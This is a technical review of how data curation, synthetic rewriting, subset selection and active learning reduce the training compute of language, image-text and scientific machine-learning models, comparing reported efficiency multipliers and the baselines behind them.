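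Almost 90% of CuraWeb's lead over DataComp-LM comes from three of the ten tests: MMLU, a harder version of MMLU, and a set of school mathematics problems. The two corpora score nearly the same on the other seven. CuraWeb therefore seems to improve knowledge and reasoning, but not common sense or reading comprehension.

The ranking of the older corpora also varies between sets of tests. Nemotron-CC beat DataComp-LM in Nvidia's tests but lost to it in Meituan's, perhaps because the tests and model sizes differ. It is hard to say which of the leading corpora is best, because the makers of each new corpus choose the tests and the gaps are only a point or two. It seems safer to conclude that FineWeb-Edu is the weakest of these corpora, since it had the lowest average in both sets of tests.

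### Letting a model rewrite the web

The largest multipliers come from synthetic data. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) describes BeyondWeb, a method that uses small language models to rewrite web pages in many formats and styles. DatologyAI trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on 14 tests. A model trained on BeyondWeb needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the final accuracy of one trained on RedPajama, a collection of web text. The claim that BeyondWeb makes training 7.7 times faster comes from this comparison.

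DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in reporting a large speed-up. Its choice of baseline also raised the figure. The company picked RedPajama because it has had very little curation, while BeyondWeb starts from an already selected part of the DataComp-LM data. The factor of 7.7 therefore measures the combined effect of filtering and rewriting. Against the rewritten text in Nemotron-CC, a much stronger baseline, the speed-up was 2.7 times.

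*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is a good counterweight because it compares several kinds of synthetic data under one protocol, and the researchers had no product to sell. The team, mostly at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to rephrase pages from Common Crawl, either as clear prose or as questions and answers, and to write textbook chapters from scratch. They then measured the trained models' loss on varied English text held out from training.

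Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on the raw web pages, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. But a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. A finer search over mixtures also found that about 30% rephrased text worked best. DatologyAI also used mixtures when it compared synthetic datasets, with 40% synthetic text and 60% web text, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

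Kang and colleagues point to gaps in coverage to explain why a mixture helps so much when rephrased text alone doesn't help at all. Every source lacks some words that are common in the test texts, and a model does badly on words it has rarely seen. Mixing sources fills some of these gaps. This can't be the whole explanation, because raw Common Crawl had the word frequencies closest to those of the test texts, yet models trained on it did worse than models trained on the mixtures. Rephrased text seems to offer something else, perhaps cleaner and more explicit statements, that is only useful alongside the variety of real pages.

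The factor of 5 to 10 is relative to completely unfiltered web text, which no serious developer would train on today. For the larger budgets, it also depends partly on extrapolation, from curves that Kang and colleagues fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and extended to 8 trillion. According to their fits, the mixture would reach a lower loss than raw web text even with unlimited data and model size. If this is right, the multiplier grows with the budget until no amount of raw web text can match the mixture.

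Both papers help answer the previous section's question of whether rewriting works only because a stronger model adds its own knowledge. If so, larger rewriting models should produce better training data. Kang and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion parameters did better than one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better and was sometimes worse. DatologyAI saw little gain beyond 3 billion. It also found that simple summaries of web pages worked as well as Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories that a model wrote from its own knowledge. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the new form of the text.

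Su and colleagues did not check whether their rewriting model had preserved the facts. When they replaced low-quality pages with rewritten versions, the average benchmark score rose from 52.5 to 54.0, but the score on MMLU, which depends heavily on factual knowledge, fell from 48.2 to 47.1. They suggest that rewriting may have introduced misinformation.

### A thousand examples

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, have achieved striking results with the smallest training sets. One is s1, the model from the previous section that solved 56.7% of a mathematics competition after training on 1,000 problems. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on worked solutions from Google's Gemini. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. Ye and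 colleagues used a similar method in *LIMO* (2025) and reached 57.1% with 817 examples.

A strong reasoning model needs much more data and compute than a thousand examples and a short fine-tuning run. Alibaba had already trained the base model, which has about 32 billion parameters, on some 18 trillion tokens, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. At the speed of the DataComp-LM runs, that training would take more than 2 million H100-hours, over 300,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. The solutions from Gemini also depend on the compute that Google used for its own model.

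Ye and colleagues tested how much the base model matters by fine-tuning an older Qwen model of the same size on the same examples. The older model solved only about 10% of the competition problems. Because the examples were the same, the difference must come from what the base models had already learned.

Allen-Zhu's plausible explanation is that a short round of fine-tuning mostly improves skills the model already has. In one of his earlier experiments, a model initially trained only on flawless solutions to mathematics problems could not learn to correct mistakes through fine-tuning unless the fine-tuning lasted about as long as the initial training.

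The selected problems in *s1* worked as well as the full pool, so selecting them did save compute during fine-tuning. But fine-tuning accounts for only a few millionths of the total training compute, so reducing it has practically no effect on the number of chips needed to build such a model from scratch. The saving matters much more to a university group that can download the base model for free.

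### The multipliers side by side

Much of the spread in the published figures comes from differences in the baseline. Better data gives a multiplier of roughly 5 to 10 over raw or lightly filtered web text. The two comparisons with an already well-curated corpus on broad sets of tests give "more than 2" and 2.7. The two comparisons with Llama models are upper estimates at best, because the recipes differ and the Llama models scored slightly higher. All the figures leave out the compute spent on filtering and rewriting, and in most cases the people who made the better data also measured its effect.

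| Better data | Baseline | Model size (parameters) | Metric | Multiplier | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp-LM with code and mathematics | Llama 3 8B | 7 and 8 billion | MMLU, 64% against 66% | 6.6 | Li and colleagues |
| DataComp-LM | FineWeb-Edu | 6.9 billion | MMLU and averages of 22 and 53 tasks | More than 2 | Li and colleagues |
| FineWeb-Edu | Matrix | 1.7 billion | MMLU | About 8 | *The FineWeb Datasets* |
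| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Average of 10 tasks, 62.6 against 63.2 | About 15 | Allen-Zhu |
| BeyondWeb | RedPajama | 8 billion | Average of 14 tasks | 7.7 | DatologyAI |
| BeyondWeb | Rewritten text from Nemotron-CC | 8 billion | Average of 14 tasks | 2.7 | DatologyAI |
| One third rephrased text, two thirds web text | Unfiltered Common Crawl | Up to 3 billion | Loss on unseen text | 5 to 10, partly extrapolated | Kang and colleagues |

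## Measured savings in image and image-text models

The multipliers for language models exclude the compute used for filtering. Image classifiers are small enough for researchers to time the whole process, from choosing the data to the end of training, and the results depend heavily on the starting data. Choosing images from ImageNet, which people labelled and checked, saves little or no compute once the compute used to choose them is included, while filtering captioned pictures from the web saves a lot.

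### How selectors score images

Subset selection requires ranking images by usefulness. The survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) describes some selectors that use training dynamics, the record of how a model's answers change as it learns. One of these, called Forgetting, counts how often a model classifies an image correctly and then gets it wrong later. Images that the model never forgets usually lie far from the boundary between classes, so Forgetting discards them and keeps the images with the highest counts.

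Other selectors measure distances between images' features, the lists of numbers a trained network computes for each image. Similar images get similar numbers. Herding picks images one at a time to keep the average features of the chosen set close to the average of the whole dataset. It therefore tends to keep typical images, while Forgetting keeps difficult ones.

Gradient matching chooses training examples by their gradients. An example's gradient describes how the model's parameters would have to change to reduce the error on that example. CRAIG uses this approach to select a small set of images whose weighted gradients add up to nearly the same change as the gradients of the full dataset, so a training step on the subset has roughly the same effect as a step on all the data.

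All of these methods have to run a model over every image before discarding any, whereas random selection doesn't. Moser and colleagues note that random selection can compete with them on large, varied datasets, at least until it removes more than about 90% of the images.

### Dropping a quarter of ImageNet

The most favourable evidence is in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (Wilson, Millard and colleagues, 2026), an ICML position paper that collects results from two earlier papers on ImageNet-1K. A selector called Dyn-Unc, which uses the uncertainty of a model's predictions during training, removed 25% of the images without reducing the accuracy of a Swin Transformer, an image classifier. Another selector, InfoMax, removed about 30% without reducing the accuracy of a ResNet-34. Both cuts are somewhat larger than the fifth of ImageNet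 that Sorscher and colleagues could discard. If the number of passes through the data stays the same, cuts of 25% and 30% give compute multipliers of 1.33 and 1.43, before counting the compute used for selection.

Wilson and colleagues also measured how much energy a smaller dataset saves, using a single Nvidia A100 chip. Removing a quarter of the images cut the energy used in each pass through the dataset by 29% for ResNet-34, 33% for ResNet-50 and 24% for the Swin Transformer. Training time fell by 32%, 40% and 24%, respectively. Removing a quarter of the images also removes a quarter of the arithmetic operations, so the ResNet savings beyond 25% must come from something else, perhaps from loading fewer images.

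The accuracy and energy figures come from separate experiments, though. For the energy test, Wilson and colleagues removed images at random, which takes almost no time, whereas Dyn-Unc can need as much computation as a full training run. A developer who prunes ImageNet with Dyn-Unc and trains one model uses the computation of 1.75 full training runs instead of one. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate that the savings from training on such a subset offset the computation used to select it after three or four runs.

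Wilson and colleagues examined ten papers proposing data selection methods. Eight gave computational efficiency as a motive and three gave energy efficiency, but only six reported any time savings and only one measured energy use.

Some methods of selecting training data need less compute. Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy (2025), in *Coresets from Trajectories*, rank each training image by how closely the changes in its loss follow the changes in the loss on held-out images. The ranking requires only the loss values at various points in training. Subsets chosen with a small network also worked for larger ones, with less than 1% degradation, so the scoring model can need much less compute than the final one. But the small network still has to be trained on the full dataset first.

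### Counting the time spent on selection

In *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, Liu and Han (2026) counted the time each method spends choosing training examples as well as the time spent training. They compared 11 methods, including two that choose at random, in 1,674 runs on four datasets: CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (100,000 small pictures), CUB-200 (about 6,000 bird photographs) and ImageNet-1K. They timed selection and training on the same otherwise idle machine to make the times comparable.

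CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet each had eight time budgets. Within each budget, every method could use whichever tested combination of subset size and number of passes worked best. Selection time did not count toward the budget for three selectors that Liu and Han had not timed.

Simple strategies performed best in all sixteen comparisons. Depending on the budget, the best strategy was to train on a random subset with equal numbers from each class, a new random subset for every pass, or the whole dataset for fewer passes. It beat the best selector that fit the budget by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points. The narrow leads are less certain, because when Liu and Han randomly varied each estimate of resource use by up to 10%, a selector came out ahead at one or more of the eight CIFAR-10 budgets in 332 of 2,000 trials.

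On ImageNet, they compared strategies that take about 17 hours in total:

| Strategy | Images kept | Passes | Selection (hours) | Training (hours) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 100% | 44 | 0 | 17.1 | 66.17% |
| Random, balanced by class | 70% | 63 | 0 | 17.4 | 65.83% |
| Herding | 50% | 59 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 64.12% |
| Forgetting | 50% | 64 | 4.6 | 12.8 | 63.24% |

The usual 90 passes over the full dataset give 67.8%. Planning for half as many passes halves the compute and loses less than two points, and none of the selectors in this comparison offered a better trade-off. The ranking was the same with a budget of about 10 hours.

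One reason is that selection takes a large fixed amount of time. Herding first trains a scoring model and then extracts features from every image, which takes the same time however many images it keeps. Liu and Han estimate that this full scan accounts for 95% to more than 99% of Herding's selection time, depending on the dataset. Choosing 5% of ImageNet therefore takes almost as long as choosing 70%. For a 5% subset, selection took 62% to 77% of the total time across the selectors they timed. At the smallest time budgets, none of these selectors could finish choosing. The quickest needed 84 seconds on CIFAR-10, where the smallest budget was 64 seconds.

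Scanning only part of the dataset might reduce this overhead. In a small trial on Tiny ImageNet, Herding scanned half the images and kept 92% of its advantage over random selection for 5% subsets and 73% for 10% subsets.

But Herding still lost all sixteen comparisons when Liu and Han set its selection time to zero, because more data helped more than better-chosen data. For example, the 10% of Tiny ImageNet that Herding chose gave 3.9 points more than a random 10%, but a random 14% would have matched it. The time Herding spent on selection would have been enough to train on a random 30%.

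Training on only the hardest images can work much worse than training on a random selection. EL2N keeps the images on which a partly trained model's answers are furthest from the correct label. A new model trained on 5% of CIFAR-10 chosen this way reached 15% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and 55.5% for the worst of 30 random subsets. Scoring the images later in training raised accuracy to 32%, still 30 points below random selection. This fits Sorscher and colleagues' finding that hard examples help only when data are abundant. When half the images or more were kept, the Forgetting method often performed best, but the choice of method made little difference.

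Some older comparisons of selection methods are also unreliable. Liu and Han found nine errors in DeepCore, a widely used library of these methods. One error made the Herding method choose the farthest image instead of the nearest, and fixing it raised accuracy by 5.9 points in a test on CIFAR-10.

Their benchmark covers only methods that choose a subset once, before training. It excludes language-model pretraining and methods that create synthetic images. It also leaves out Dyn-Unc and InfoMax, so it doesn't refute the accuracy results that Wilson and colleagues collected. Liu and Han trained every scoring model from scratch to keep outside knowledge out of the comparison. A developer can often skip this training by scoring images with a model that someone else has already trained, as most web-scale image filters do.

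### DataComp and captioned images from the web

Image-text models learn from pictures and the text that accompanies them online. The best-known, OpenAI's CLIP, has one network for images and another for text. Training pushes the output for each image towards the output for its own caption and away from the outputs for other captions. The trained model can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of possible classes. Web captions are a poor guide to what a picture shows, since many are file names, slogans or text about something else.

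*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced the contest that DataComp-LM later adapted for text. Its pool contains 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, and the standard model is a CLIP model tested on 38 tasks. The training recipe fixes the number of pairs the model processes, so a smaller training set means more passes over the data but the same compute.

Their best filter combined two rules. It kept the 30% of pairs whose image and caption matched best according to an existing CLIP model, and among these it kept only images resembling those in ImageNet. This left 1.4 billion pairs. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet at the contest's four scales, where the larger scales mostly use larger models as well:

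| Pairs processed | No filter | Best-matching 30% | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 2.5% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| 128 million | 17.6% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| 1.28 billion | 45.9% | 57.8% | 63.1% |
| 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 76.4% | 79.2% |

Random subsets did not produce this gain. Models trained on larger random subsets did better, so the improvement comes from which pairs the filter keeps. Some of it reflects specialization, since one of the filter's rules selects images similar to those in the test. The average score across all 38 tasks at the largest scale rose less, by 4.2 points, from 62.1 to 66.3.

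Gadre and colleagues also claim a ninefold saving in compute. Their model scored 79.2% on ImageNet, while a larger model trained on LAION-2B, an earlier web collection, scored 78.5% with nine times the compute. Like the comparisons with Llama, this one mixes the effect of the data with the effects of model size and training length. It also leaves out the compute used for filtering. Scoring a pair takes about a third of the operations needed to train on it, so scoring the whole pool with a CLIP model of the same size would add about a third to the run's compute and reduce the saving from ninefold to just under sevenfold.

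### JEST

A fixed filter gives each image-text pair the same score throughout training, even though a pair that is useful early may be of no use later. *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) describes JEST, a Google DeepMind method that selects data during training. At each step, JEST draws a large "super-batch" of candidates, typically 163,840 pairs, and trains the model on the most useful 32,768.

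JEST scores each image-text pair by comparing two losses, one from the model in training and the other from a reference model already trained on carefully curated pairs. The pair's "learnability" is the first loss minus the second. Learnability is low when the new model already handles the pair well, because both losses are low. It is also low when the caption has nothing to do with the picture, because both losses are high. It is high only when the new model does badly on a pair and the reference model does well, which suggests that there is something to learn.

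JEST scores pairs jointly because the difficulty of a pair depends on the rest of the batch. A photograph of a spaniel is easy to match with its caption if the other captions describe cars and buildings, but much harder if they describe other spaniels. JEST therefore fills the batch in 16 stages. It chooses the first 2,048 pairs on their own scores, then at each later stage scores the remaining candidates in combination with the pairs already chosen. Discarding more candidates kept improving the model with joint scoring, but not when Evans and colleagues scored each pair separately.

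This extra scoring takes a lot of compute. Let F be the compute needed to run the model forwards on one pair. Training on the pair takes about 3F. If JEST discards 80% of the candidates, it scores five for every one it keeps, which takes 5F, but training can reuse one of those forward passes. The total is 3F + 5F − F = 7F, or 2.33 times the compute of ordinary training. A variant called Flexi-JEST reduces this to 1.10 times by scoring images at low resolution and training on half of the selected batch at low resolution too.

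The baseline was SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that had trained on 40 billion examples. With the better of two reference models, JEST needed up to 13 times fewer training steps to match it. Flexi-JEST trained on 4 billion examples and used 11% of SigLIP's compute. It scored 0.9 points higher than SigLIP on average across two ImageNet tests and two image-caption matching tests. Full JEST used 23% of SigLIP's compute and scored 2.8 points higher than SigLIP.

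These figures leave out the compute used to train the reference model on 5 billion examples. If each of those examples took the usual amount of compute, including them would reduce Flexi-JEST's saving from about ninefold to about fourfold. Preparing the curated pairs also took compute, because another model wrote new captions for some of them. A laboratory that trains many models can spread this extra compute across them, but the first model doesn't get the full saving.

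### Results since JEST

Later research has mostly supported selection during training. In *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models* (2024), it outperformed distillation (training a small model to imitate a stronger one) at budgets from 3 billion to 13 billion examples. *ELIP* (2025), a paper on image search, calls about 200 GPU-days for 12 million pairs prohibitive and therefore uses JEST's learnability score to train on only the top 10% of batches.

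Rewriting captions also looks promising. *HQ-CLIP* (2025) reports that a model trained on 150 million pairs with model-written captions slightly outperformed one trained on a filtered set of 2 billion pairs. On COCO, a standard test of matching images to captions, they scored 52.5% and 51.9%. The saving is in distinct pairs and doesn't account for the compute used to write the captions.

New filters have become harder to compare with the original DataComp results because they start from a smaller pool than the 2023 filters did. The contest distributes links instead of images, and many links have died. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that 22.3% of the images in the 128-million-pair pool were missing by June 2024. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) found that only 8.77 million of the 12.8 million pairs in the smallest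 pool were still available.

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models at Google DeepMind on up to 100 billion image-text pairs. At that scale, scores hardly improved on common Western-centred benchmarks but did improve on tests of cultural diversity and less widely used languages. They also found that filtering with CLIP can reduce the cultural diversity of a dataset. Part of the saving from a filter may therefore come from dropping material that the usual benchmarks don't test.

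### Why noisy pools leave more to save

If half the image-text pairs in a pool have useless captions, a perfect filter doubles the value of each training step and loses nothing useful. ImageNet has few useless examples, so a selector can only remove near-repeats and easy cases. Each removal slightly reduces variety, which matters because the model already makes dozens of passes over the data. In the largest DataComp run, by contrast, the unfiltered model trained on each pair only once, and training on the best 11% about nine times gave better results.

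Evans and colleagues tested this by training on the same web collection with and without a filter that kept images with matching captions. Ordinary training gave 73.6% on ImageNet with the filter and 69.4% without it. JEST gave 76.9% and 76.7%, so it could handle the noise without the filter. They also tried keeping the examples with the highest loss, much as EL2N does. This helped slightly when they discarded half the candidates, but results quickly got worse when they discarded more, probably because many of the hardest pairs on the web are mismatched.

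The compute needed to judge the data also differs. The selectors in Liu and Han's benchmark needed hours of training on ImageNet itself. A web filter can use an existing model that already recognizes good captions, so it needs only one forward pass per image-text pair.

Once a web collection is fairly clean, further filtering can do harm. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an early experiment with an image generator, using web images that already had duplicates removed and new captions added. Adding a filter that limited properties such as brightness and shape made the generated images worse overall. The score for writing legible text in images fell from 0.52 to 0.12, and the developers dropped the filter.

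## Measured savings in scientific machine learning

The web pages and photographs in the last two sections existed before anyone selected them, so better selection could save compute only during training. In many sciences, researchers have to make the training data. A model that predicts the properties of materials learns from examples with known answers, called labels, and producing each label may require a simulation or a laboratory experiment. Needing fewer labels saves compute both before and during training, if researchers can tell which examples matter before labeling them.

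Most labels in chemistry and materials science come from density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximation to the quantum mechanics of electrons. Public databases now hold DFT results for millions of crystals.

### How much of a materials database a model needs

In *Exploiting redundancy in large materials datasets for efficient machine learning*, Li, Persaud and colleagues (2023) measured how much of three materials databases a model can do without. They set aside a random 10% of each database as a test set and treated the rest as the pool. They trained a model on 80% of the pool, tested it on the other 20%, deleted the materials it predicted best, and repeated this until only 5% of the pool was left. They counted data as redundant if deleting them raised the error on the test set by less than 10%.

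The share of training data that could be deleted depended on the model. To predict formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), a random forest, which averages many decision trees, needed 13% to 17% of the pool. XGBoost, a stronger method based on decision trees, needed 20% to 30%, and a neural network called ALIGNN needed 30% to 55%. The headline figure of 95% redundant data comes from the easiest case, in which the tree-based models predicted band gaps (which affect how well a material conducts electricity) in the OQMD database. ALIGNN needed 10% of the data for the same task.

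ALIGNN was also by far the most accurate of the three on formation energy. On one database, its error with all the data was 0.064 electronvolts per atom, compared with 0.187 for the random forest. So some of the data that looked redundant for the random forest held information that a better model could use. But the extra accuracy may not matter much in practice, because a 10% rise in ALIGNN's error is about 0.006 electronvolts per atom, while DFT differs from experiment by around 0.1.

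Li and colleagues also tested the models on materials added in later versions of the databases. Errors on these were often more than three times as high as on the ordinary test set, and in the worst case more than seven times, even for models trained on the whole pool. Models trained on 5% to 30% of the pool did only about 10% worse on the new materials, so the deleted data gave little protection. Covering more kinds of material did help. A heavily pruned set from the 2021 version of one database gave much better predictions for 2021 materials than a set ten times larger from the 2018 version, and about equally good ones for 2018 materials.

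A subset chosen with one type of model also worked well for the other types. But a subset chosen for predicting formation energy was barely better than a random one for predicting band gaps. A database that serves many purposes therefore can't shrink as much as the figures for a single property suggest.

This kind of pruning saves no simulations, because researchers need the label of every material to find out which ones the model predicts well.

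### Active learning, step by step

Active learning chooses examples before anyone labels them. Smith, Nebgen and colleagues (2018), in *Less is more*, used it to build ANI-1x, a training set for an interatomic potential. A potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them, and chemists use it in place of DFT to simulate how molecules move. An earlier dataset, ANI-1, contained DFT results for 22 million arrangements of 57,000 small organic molecules, chosen by exhaustive sampling. To build the new dataset, the team repeated five steps:

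1. They trained five neural networks on different splits of the data labelled so far.
2. They generated candidates by taking molecules from chemical databases and distorting them, for example in short simulations that heated them from 300 to 1,000 kelvin.
3. All five networks predicted the energy of each candidate.
4. They measured the disagreement as ρ = σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the five predictions and N is the number of atoms. If ρ was above 0.23 kilocalories per mole, they ran DFT on the candidate. Otherwise they discarded it.
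5. They added the new results to the training set and started again.

If five networks give very different answers, at least some of them must be wrong, but networks trained on similar data can also make the same mistake. Smith and colleagues therefore set the threshold for disagreement using molecules whose energies they already knew. A threshold of 0.23 caught 98% of the large errors, but it also selected 58% of all the structures, so many of the resulting calculations would have been unnecessary. The typical error was 7.4 kilocalories per mole on the selected structures and 1.5 on the rest.

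After 37 cycles, ANI-1x had 5.5 million structures, a quarter as many as ANI-1, and the potential trained on it was more accurate on every test. Better selection was only one reason, because in later cycles the team also added kinds of structure that ANI-1 lacked, such as amino acids and pairs of molecules. Errors on drug molecules and short protein chains then fell sharply. An intermediate version is a fairer comparison because it used molecules no larger than those in ANI-1. Trained on only 1.8 million structures, it matched or beat the older potential on most measures. Even this test was not fully independent, since the team had used five of the six benchmark sets to track its progress.

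Li and colleagues tested the same idea on their materials databases by treating the labels as unknown. They selected the materials on which the random forest and XGBoost disagreed most. For formation energy, training on 30% to 35% of the pool chosen this way matched the accuracy of training on 70% to 90% chosen at random, so it needed roughly a half to a third as many labels.

### Simulation compute against training compute

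Smith and colleagues needed 40 minutes on one Nvidia V100 chip to train a network on a million structures. Training five networks on 5.5 million structures therefore takes 5 × 5.5 × 40 = 1,100 minutes, or about 18 GPU-hours. Suppose, for illustration, that each DFT calculation takes one minute on a single processor core:

| | ANI-1 | ANI-1x |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled structures | 22 million | 5.5 million |
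| Simulation, at one minute each | 367,000 core-hours | 92,000 core-hours |
| Training the final five networks | 73 GPU-hours | 18 GPU-hours |
| Training over all cycles | 73 GPU-hours | At most 678 GPU-hours |

The last figure assumes that all 37 cycles used the full 5.5 million structures. The early cycles used fewer, so the true total was lower.

A GPU does far more work in an hour than a processor core. Even if one GPU-hour counts as 100 core-hours, simulation makes up 98% of total compute for ANI-1 and 57% for ANI-1x. Total compute falls from about 374,000 core-hours for ANI-1 to 160,000 for ANI-1x, a factor of 2.3, although the number of labels falls by a factor of four.

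Active learning probably increased the training compute in this case, because the networks had to be retrained so often. It reduced total compute only because it avoided 16.5 million simulations. The additional training comes to at most 0.13 GPU-seconds per avoided simulation, or 13 core-seconds at the same conversion rate. If a label takes less compute than that to produce, random sampling could use less compute overall.

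Training takes a larger share of the compute when models are larger. Li and colleagues mention a project that used over 16,000 GPU-days to analyse and develop models for the Open Catalyst datasets, which hold more than 260 million DFT results. That is about 5 GPU-seconds per result, compared with 0.012 GPU-seconds per structure for training the final ANI-1x networks. The 16,000 GPU-days cover many models, but at this scale a smaller dataset also saves substantial training compute.

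### Choosing for variety

Newer datasets often select structures for their variety, without repeated retraining. One is MatPES, which Kaplan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Foundational Potential Energy Surface Dataset for Materials*. They used an existing potential to simulate how the atoms move in about 282,000 crystals at room temperature, which produced 281 million snapshots. They used a trained network to describe each snapshot in numbers, then clustered similar snapshots. From each cluster they took the snapshot with the fewest atoms, because the compute for DFT typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons. After adding some known stable crystals, they ran DFT on about 505,000 structures, or one for every 560 snapshots.

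Potentials trained on the 435,000 structures in the main version of MatPES were more stable in simulations of moving atoms than potentials trained on an older set of 1.6 million. They also predicted shear stiffness better, but they were no better at predicting heat capacity and were sometimes slightly worse at predicting formation energy. The selection of structures doesn't explain all of the gains, because Kaplan and colleagues also used consistent, strict settings for their calculations, while the older set mixes two versions of DFT and settings that changed over more than a decade.

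They also report better results than with what seems to be a subset of OMat24, a Meta dataset of over 100 million structures. The OMat24 data they list contain only 1.1 million.

Moerman, Poltavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Atoms that Matter*, tested OMat24 itself. They removed some heavy elements whose DFT labels are unreliable, leaving 1.2 billion atoms, and trained potentials on subsets of 6.5 million atoms, about 0.5% of the total. They selected four subsets at random, one with DIRECT (an earlier form of the clustering method used for MatPES) and one with EnvTok. EnvTok is a new method that describes each atom by its element, its neighbours and the shape and compression of its bonds, then looks for the smallest set of structures that covers all the common descriptions. It needs no trained model and no DFT energies or forces, so researchers could use it before running any simulations.

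The paper's title calls the largest materials datasets 99% redundant, which is too strong by the standard Li and colleagues used, a 10% limit on the increase in error. On ordinary crystals, the average force error was 126 meV/Å with the full dataset and 149 to 151 meV/Å, or 18% to 20% higher, with subsets that left out over 99% of the data. The error in formation energy was 13% to 32% higher. These increases are small for such a large reduction in data, but they exceed the limit. On ordinary crystals, random subsets did about as well as those selected by other methods.

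Selection mattered much more in unusual conditions. The table compares typical force errors for two kinds of structure, using only atoms for which the full model's error was 200 to 400 meV/Å. Low-dimensional structures, such as layers, chains and isolated fragments, are absent from OMat24.

| | Full OMat24 | Random | DIRECT | EnvTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median force error, ordinary crystals (meV/Å) | 279 | 335 | 343 | 327 |
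| Median force error, low-dimensional structures (meV/Å) | 284 | 421 | 391 | 420 |
| Simulations that broke down under extreme heat and pressure | 39% | 27% | 11% | 8% |
| Average error in energy barriers for moving lithium (electronvolts) | 0.146 | 0.148 | 0.116 | 0.124 |

For the third row, Moerman and colleagues simulated 80 mixtures of materials while raising the temperature to 3,000 kelvin and the pressure to 500 gigapascals. The potential trained on the full dataset was the least stable. Both targeted methods picked more strongly compressed structures than random selection did, which probably explains their advantage.

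The lithium results depend heavily on a few large errors. The full-data model had the lowest median error on barriers, but the worst 5% of its predictions raised its average. The average errors of the models trained on random subsets varied a lot from one draw to the next. On low-dimensional structures, by contrast, the full-data model was clearly better than any model trained on a subset, so the "redundant" data still helped with some structures outside the training set.

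Disagreement-based selection is also still in use. Moerman and colleagues cite MP-ALOE, a 2025 dataset built by applying active learning to about 100 million candidate structures and running DFT in batches of around 100,000.

### Redundant data or a saturated model?

When more data stop improving a score, the data may be redundant, or the model or test may be saturated, meaning that the new examples contain something new but the model can't learn it or the test can't detect it. Neither is evidence of good selection, which requires a chosen subset to beat a random one of the same size. Deleting redundant data is safe for any model, but data that a saturated model can't use may become valuable when someone builds a better one.

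Single-cell models learn from records of the genes active in individual cells. In *Evaluating the role of pretraining dataset size and diversity* (2026), DenAdel, Hughes and colleagues trained 400 such models on a collection of 22.2 million cells and ran 6,400 experiments. Performance tended to level off with a fraction of the data developers now use, and the team found no clear scaling law. This result alone doesn't establish whether the cells are redundant or the models are saturated.

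*scTab*, a paper on a model that identifies cell types, compares two ways of shrinking a dataset, by removing donors or by removing cells. Accuracy depended strongly on the number of donors but much less on the number of cells, so many cells from the same donor must be redundant.

In *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) studied Geneformer, a model that learns to fill in missing genes. With equal amounts of data, a newer and more varied collection gave a lower loss than an older one, though the newer data also had more detected genes per cell. The loss on unseen cells also kept falling as the model grew, up to 316 million parameters. On four gene-related tasks, the largest version did better without task-specific training than rival methods did with it. This suggests that model size had partly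 limited performance, so a plateau measured with today's single-cell models may not hold for larger ones.

AMPLIFY, a protein language model released in 2024, shows how hard it can be to attribute a saving to data. Such models learn from sequences of amino acids. AMPLIFY's developers, the Canadian research institute Mila and the drug company Amgen, removed sequences that were not real proteins and corrected for biases in the databases. According to Mila's *Is Bigger Always Better?*, AMPLIFY competes with another model, ESM-2, and beats it on some tasks, with 43 times fewer parameters and 17 times less training compute. But *Protein Language Models*, the paper on AMPLIFY, also describes a modern architecture and more efficient code. The factor of 17 reflects all of these changes, and the share due to better data is unknown.

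The tests may also be too easy to show what a larger model has learned. Frey et al. (2024), in *Cramming Protein Language Model Training in 24 GPU Hours*, trained a 67-million-parameter model on one GPU in a day. On tests of how mutations affect a protein's fitness, it did about as well as a model trained for over 15,000 times as many GPU-hours. The similar scores are more likely due to saturated tests than to a 15,000-fold gain in efficiency.

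On other tests, more protein data still help. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* describes models trained on yearly snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. Their predictions of protein function improved as the database grew, though not every year, and showed no sign of saturation.

In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. The rebuilt model reached about 90% of its final accuracy in about 3% of the training time. It also performed surprisingly well when trained on small but varied sets, some with only 1,000 experimental structures. However, these structures are only part of the data the model uses. For each protein, it also receives an alignment of related sequences, which holds a lot of information about the protein's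 shape.

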